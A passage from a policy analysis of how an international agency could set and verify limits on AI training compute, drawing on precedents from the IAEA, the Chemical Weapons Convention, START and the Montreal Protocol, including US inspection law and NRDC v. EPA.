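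Another reply is that states could approve each new definition on the agency's advice, much as additions to the IAEA's list of nuclear materials need their acceptance. In the invented example, moving from "updates only" to "direct work" adds 23% to the count, more than the 10% change that triggers a vote under the illustrative clause. But the agency would still draft the options and estimate their effects. It would also have to judge which projects were realistic, since almost any correction could make a large difference to a sufficiently unusual run.

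Approval also takes time, about fourteen months under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes. If a developer wants to start a run with a new method in the meantime, someone has to decide whether the run is legal. The developer's own government would have a reason to leave the new method out of the count. If the agency decides instead, it makes a rule that lasts at least until states vote.

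The agency would therefore keep some discretion under any treaty. It would make temporary rulings on new methods while states deliberated, decide how often to inspect each site, and judge whether a mismatch in the records was an error or a sign of cheating. These powers are much smaller than the power to choose the growth rate. Governments could restrict them further by requiring the agency to publish its inspection criteria and apply them equally to every member. They could also make each temporary ruling lapse after six months unless governments confirmed it.

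The treaty would also have to make confirmed definitions binding without requiring each parliament to ratify them separately. Otherwise a government could return to an older definition under which its project was legal, as Iran did in 2007.

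## What states would have to cede under each mandate

Under every mandate, a state would accept a limit on its own developers and some way for others to check compliance. The mandates differ mainly in who can change the limit later and how much information the agency needs. The table assumes that members of a rule-setting agency cannot opt out of the limit, because an opt-out by a leading state would defeat it.

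| What a state cedes | Inspection-only mandate | Rule-setting mandate | Divided mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Chips, data centres and large training runs | The same, plus evidence of how fast methods improve | The same as for rule-setting, though the agency only advises |
| Physical access | Inspectors at declared sites and sometimes elsewhere | The same, or audits of the national regulator | The same as for inspection-only |
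| Control of the number | Nothing beyond the formula it ratified | The agency can change the number | Other states can outvote it, within fixed bounds |
| Control of the counting rules | Temporary rulings on new methods | Most definitions | Small corrections, if no state objects |
| Domestic law-making | One law with a known schedule | A law that follows whatever number the agency adopts | A law that follows votes within the bounds |
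| Military programmes | Inspection of military computing | The same, plus the agency's control over the size of military runs | The same, plus a bounded vote on their size |
| Right to leave | Some months' notice | Longer notice, since leaving is the only way to refuse a rule | Notice longer than the delay before a new rate applies |

### Information and counting rules

Governments already report detailed figures on regulated industries. Parties to the Montreal Protocol declare each year how much of each listed chemical they make, import and export. Under Article 67 of ICAO's founding convention, states have their international airlines file traffic reports, cost statistics and financial statements. A compute inspectorate would need comparable figures for chips and training runs.

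An agency that sets or recommends a growth rate would also need developers' test scores and compute totals to estimate how much compute developers save by using better methods. Under a divided mandate, states could give the agency less of this information and accept poorer advice. If the agency set the rules, however, poor evidence might lead it to choose a bad limit that every member had to follow.

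The closest precedent among rivals for the counting rules is the commission created by START I, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow that entered into force in 1994. Wasil and colleagues describe how its diplomats, military officials and technical experts settled implementation questions by consensus, so neither government ceded anything. Its successor under New START, a 2011 treaty, also decided by consensus. Consensus among many countries is harder to reach. Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use technology. If a compute treaty required consensus for every new definition, one member could block those too.

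### What nuclear-armed states let inspectors see

The NPT does not require its five recognised nuclear-armed states to accept inspections. The United States and Britain offered to accept some in December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. The offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

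The American agreement with the IAEA, INFCIRC/288, dates from 18 November 1977. It covers nuclear material throughout the United States, except at facilities linked to activities with "direct national security significance". The United States writes the list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses from that list where to apply safeguards. The United States can remove a facility at any time it chooses. It normally has to tell the agency beforehand, but not in exceptional circumstances. It can also move material out of a listed facility after giving notice, which ends safeguards on that material. The agency needs American consent for the inspectors it sends.

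The IAEA uses little of the access it has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported around 2012 that more than 265 licensed facilities were on the list and that the IAEA had selected four. By 2022 the only American site under safeguards was a storage facility, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

China declared in 1985 that it would make a similar offer and signed its agreement in 1988, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China offered only some of its civilian facilities, and in 2022 the agency was applying safeguards to one power reactor and one enrichment plant. China has also adopted an Additional Protocol, but Hiroshima for Peace notes that its version does not provide for the extra visits that inspectors can make in many other countries.

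These exclusions do little harm to the NPT, because the treaty lets the five states keep their weapons. Inspections of American reactors serve mainly to show other countries that American companies carry a similar burden. According to the agreement's preamble, the IAEA should spend no more on them than this purpose requires.

Under a compute limit, by contrast, the United States and China would most need inspecting. Suppose the treaty copied the American exclusion, and the government declared that a data centre with 300,000 chips had direct national security significance. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could pass the illustrative limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months, and inspectors would have no right to see it. A government that bought AI from a private developer for its armed forces could also claim the exclusion for that developer's data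 centre. It could even take a site off the list for one training run.

INFCIRC/288 requires the IAEA to choose and inspect sites without discriminating between American companies in similar positions. This rule would be worth copying because AI developers would want the same protection. A company that had to show inspectors its data centre would run a greater risk of leaks than a competitor that did not.

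A leading state could also open some data centres to inspection before any treaty existed. The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. A similar clause for an AI agency would let the United States or China test inspections at a few commercial sites, although these would prove little about the sites left out.

### Inspections under American law

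The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more of its leading members than the NPT does. It bans chemical weapons for all members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023 under international inspection. The convention also covers private chemical plants, so Congress had to decide in 1998 how foreign inspectors could enter them.

U.S. law, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, requires the government to first ask the owner for consent to an inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can obtain an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report under the convention and that the inspectorate selected it properly. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects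 a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law at the site. Once a court or the owner has authorised an inspection, wilfully obstructing it is illegal.

A similar law for compute would probably work for routine visits to declared data centres, but less well for unexplained sites. Inspectors might want to enter a building because it used a surprising amount of electricity, but a judge could decide that this fell short of probable cause. Even a successful warrant application would take time, and, as in the earlier examples, a run can exceed a low limit within weeks.

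The law also bars inspectors from examining research data unless the convention requires it, and bars any sample from leaving the United States for analysis. Logs of a training run are research data on most readings of the term, so a compute treaty would have to require access to them explicitly. If Congress also barred copies of the logs from leaving the country, inspectors would have to analyse them in the United States, using equipment that both they and the company trusted.

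Under American law, the President can refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. Another part of Title 22 lets the President object to an individual inspector, and no court can review that objection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, gives a state no right to block a challenge inspection. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one, by a three-quarters majority. No country has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the conflict between the convention and American law is untested.

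A President's power to refuse inspections on security grounds would hamper compute inspectors more than chemical weapons inspectors. Refusing access to a chemical plant would arouse suspicion because few plants have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out. But a President could give a plausible security reason for closing almost any large AI data centre to inspectors, since rivals would want to know what was inside. The treaty could limit the damage by allowing other members to treat a refusal as a failure to verify compliance and restrict chip sales in response.

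### Military programmes

The two best-known models for an AI agency exclude much military activity. Article 3 of ICAO's convention limits it to civil aircraft, excluding those used in military, customs and police services. IAEA safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities. Even a state without nuclear weapons can ask to remove nuclear material from safeguards for a military use the NPT does not ban, such as fuelling a submarine.

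Governments let chemical weapons inspectors into military sites because they had promised to give up the weapons stored there. Under a compute growth allowance, armed forces would keep using AI and would only have to train smaller models than they otherwise might. Letting inspectors near these active programmes would be a larger concession than showing them weapons due to be destroyed.

START I, the arms control treaty between the superpowers, is a more useful example. It let each side carry out short-notice inspections and post inspectors permanently at certain missile facilities of the other. Wasil and colleagues note that these inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. They did not need to look into smaller ones. A compute treaty could likewise exempt military computers too small to exceed the limit, which would leave most weapons and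 vehicles outside inspection.

But the START inspectors worked for the other superpower, which made their reports easier for their own government to trust. Scher and colleagues follow this model and plan for American and Chinese verification alongside the agency's. Both countries might find an international team insufficient on its own, so an agency would probably have to share its work with inspectors from the rival state.

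### A vote abroad and the law at home

A treaty can oblige a government to restrict training runs, but the government can usually punish a company only under domestic law. Under an inspection-only mandate, Congress could write the full schedule into one statute, with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028, about 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2029 and so on. If another body can revise the limits, Congress has to decide how each revision takes effect.

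The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) shows how this can fail. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they approved 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Of that, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

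The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a rule allowing the full amount, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that the parties' decisions required the EPA to reduce new production to account for larger stocks, keep those stocks for critical users and check whether farmers could manage with less. American law allowed exemptions only so far as they were consistent with the Protocol, so the NRDC claimed that breaking the decisions also broke American law.

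The court ruled against NRDC on 29 August 2006. It found that the decisions were agreements made after ratification, not "law" that federal courts could enforce. If they were law, Congress would have given law-making power to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges read the Protocol as an "agreement to agree" on exemptions, which let them avoid ruling on whether the Constitution permits either. They wrote that if members of a treaty to save fuel later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think this had changed American law.

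The ruling did not free the United States from its promises to other governments, which could still press it to comply. Some lawyers also argue that the decisions bind the country under international law. But *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argued that the ruling had consequences well beyond ozone policy, because many international bodies make decisions of this kind.

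Suppose a compute treaty let its members decide each year's limit, and an American statute simply required companies to respect the treaty. In May 2030 the members lower the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.1 OOM, cutting the 2031 limit from 4 × 10²⁷ to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An American company then carries out a run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States has broken its promise to the other members, but the company can argue that the vote never became American law.

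Enforcement would also depend on who could sue. NRDC could sue because experts had calculated that its members faced an extra lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. Nobody could calculate the risk from one oversized training run so precisely, so a compute statute would need to make a government department responsible for enforcement and might need to give it a legal duty to act.

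### How Congress could give a new number automatic effect

The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not cover adjustments, the binding changes to the Protocol's limits that take effect without ratification. NRDC and the EPA agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. Congress had defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto", so its statute allowed for future changes.

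A compute treaty could therefore put its growth rate in the main text and call each revision an adjustment, and Congress could include future adjustments in its definition of the treaty. A vote to revise the rate would then bind companies without a new act of Congress. This method might not survive a legal challenge, because the court's concern about giving law-making power to foreigners could also apply to adjustments. Senior Judge Harry Edwards, who concurred, stressed that the ruling was narrow, so neither side could rely on it to settle the point.

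Congress could reduce the risk by fixing the range itself. It might set the starting limit and direct the Commerce Department to apply any rate between 0.1 and 0.3 OOM that the treaty's members adopted. In a 1928 case, the Supreme Court upheld a similar domestic law, which allowed the President to raise or lower tariffs by up to half under a standard set by Congress. However, an American official made those changes, whereas foreign governments would help choose the rate under a compute treaty. A rule-setting agency without bounds would be harder to defend, since Congress could not know what it was authorising.

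Congress could instead let an American regulator turn each vote into a rule, as the EPA did for methyl bromide. This is legally safer but slower. The EPA took nine months to issue a final rule after the March 2004 decision, but the illustrative clause might leave only six months between a vote and the date a new rate applied. The statute could shorten the process by leaving the regulator only the arithmetic to do.

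Even then, Congress could change its mind. Under American law a later statute can override an earlier treaty, although the country remains bound internationally. Congress took a milder step on methyl bromide in 1998, when it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's timetable as it stood on 21 October of that year and not to impose a stricter one. Later tightening would therefore not take effect automatically in American law. A Congress worried about China might add the same condition to a compute law, which would let the agency's votes raise the American limit but not lower it.

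### When states grant such powers

*Measuring International Authority* (2017), by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, estimates how much authority states have handed over to 76 international organisations. It scores each organisation from 0 to 1 on two scales. "Delegation" is the authority states give to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts. "Pooling" is the authority they exercise together through votes that no single government can block. A vote scores lower if its result is not binding or needs ratification.

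These definitions help to separate two kinds of concession that are both associated with the word "agency". IAEA inspectors are international staff who reach technical findings, so their work involves delegation. Governments on ICAO's Council vote on standards, which is pooling, although the right to opt out weakens it. A compute treaty with a divided mandate would combine delegated inspection with a pooled vote on the rate of compute growth. A state might accept either concession without the other. For example, it might trust neutral engineers to count chips but refuse to be outvoted by its rivals.

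In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Marks argue that states with little in common can still cooperate on a specific task through a fairly complete contract. Letting an organisation decide matters the contract didn't foresee takes more trust and usually some sense of shared community. The European Union's members had that trust and sense of community when they let common institutions make law. The United States and China do not, which suggests they would be more likely to accept a formula with narrow bounds than to give an agency open power to set limits.

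In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom observe that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

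On this view, ICAO's record is less relevant to a compute limit than its near-universal membership suggests. Airlines would want compatible radios and runways even without a treaty, so most ICAO standards are shallow, requiring little that wouldn't happen anyway. Training compute has been growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A limit of 0.2 OOM a year would be a very deep agreement, because after three years it would hold the largest run to about a thirtieth of its expected size. A limit of 0.6 OOM would be much easier to entrust to an agency, but it would slow development much less.

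The argument also bears on the choice of mandate, because a state that cedes control of the growth limit accepts that a shallow agreement may later become deep. If the agency could lower the rate from 0.6 to 0.1 by a vote, members would have to judge the treaty by the strictest limit it allows as well as the first one. Bounds on the rate reduce this uncertainty, but they don't solve the basic problem that each state needs confidence that others will make the same sacrifice.

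### The right to leave

Most treaties of this kind let states withdraw after giving notice. Members of the NPT can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea did, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days'. A state leaving ICAO's convention must give a year's notice. INFCIRC/288 normally lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT, but if either side asks for changes and the two cannot agree, either can end it on six months' notice.

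The notice period matters more when other states can change the limit. Under the illustrative clause, a new rate applies at least six months after the vote. If a member could leave on three months' notice, it could wait for the result and withdraw before the lower rate applied, so the vote would bind only states willing to accept it. A one-year notice period would prevent most such exits, but if new rates took effect only on 1 January each year, some would still start more than a year after the vote. The treaty could therefore also hold a departing state, throughout its notice period, to any rate adopted before it gave notice.

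Presidents have withdrawn the United States from arms treaties without a vote in Congress, but they cannot repeal a law. If Congress had written the limit into a statute, that statute would still restrict American companies after withdrawal unless it included a clause ending it along with the treaty. Congress would probably insist on such a clause, since few legislators would want American developers to obey a limit that foreign ones no longer had to.

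### Whether inspection is the smaller concession

Going by the table, an inspection-only mandate appears to require the smallest concession, since it leaves states the most control over the growth limit. A country that leads in AI might rank the concessions differently, because a lower growth rate restricts its rivals too, whereas a leaked secret helps only them. If inspectors revealed a training method that halved the compute a model needed, a rival would gain the equivalent of eighteen months of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, though they think the danger from superintelligent AI justifies that risk.

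Some evidence suggests that governments value secrecy this highly. The United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would still observe the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. For a time, at least, they preferred keeping the limits without inspections to giving up both. They could do this partly because each had long experience of the other's arsenal and could watch it by satellite. Countries in a compute treaty would start without either advantage.

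The comparison favours letting the home country's regulator inspect companies while the agency audits the regulator, as ICAO does. Fewer foreigners would then see model secrets. But Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust an American regulator's word that an American company had stayed within the limit, and American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese regulator. The comparison does not favour a rule-setting agency by itself, because someone would also have to check compliance with the limit it set.

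Managed access is meant to let the inspected state protect sensitive items while still giving inspectors enough evidence to do their job. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve inspectors' concerns in another way. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) records that President Bush sent the American Additional Protocol to the Senate in 2002 with a side arrangement listing some of the measures the United States would use to manage access and protect national security information.

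These methods transfer only partly to a data centre. At a chemical plant, inspectors can take a sample from a pipe while the computers stay covered, but in a data centre the evidence is on the computers. Inspectors could count chips and examine network links without seeing a model, but they would learn only what the site could do, not how large its training runs had been.

Checking the runs themselves would require a way to verify secret records without reading them. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied a similar problem, which was how to verify material from dismantled warheads without revealing its design. They developed instruments that took classified measurements behind an "information barrier" and displayed only whether an object passed a test. An equivalent device could read a company's training logs inside its data centre and report the total number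 of operations, or only whether it was above the limit. INFCIRC/288 already contains a simpler protection, which lets the IAEA examine sensitive design information on American premises without taking it away.

Both sides would have to trust the device. The company would worry that the device could copy secrets, and inspectors would worry that the company had altered it or fed it false logs. The nuclear instruments show that engineers can design such a barrier, but they never entered routine use, so it is still unproven that governments will rely on one. Inspectors would still learn each site's location and capacity, which a military planner might value even if the model stayed hidden.

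Managed access works best if the limit counts only operations. If it counted effective compute, inspectors would have to know which methods a developer had used and how much compute they saved, which is what companies most want to hide. States could avoid this disclosure by keeping the limit in plain operations and lowering the growth rate as methods improved. They would protect more of their secrets but would have to revise the rate more often, and so give up more control over it.
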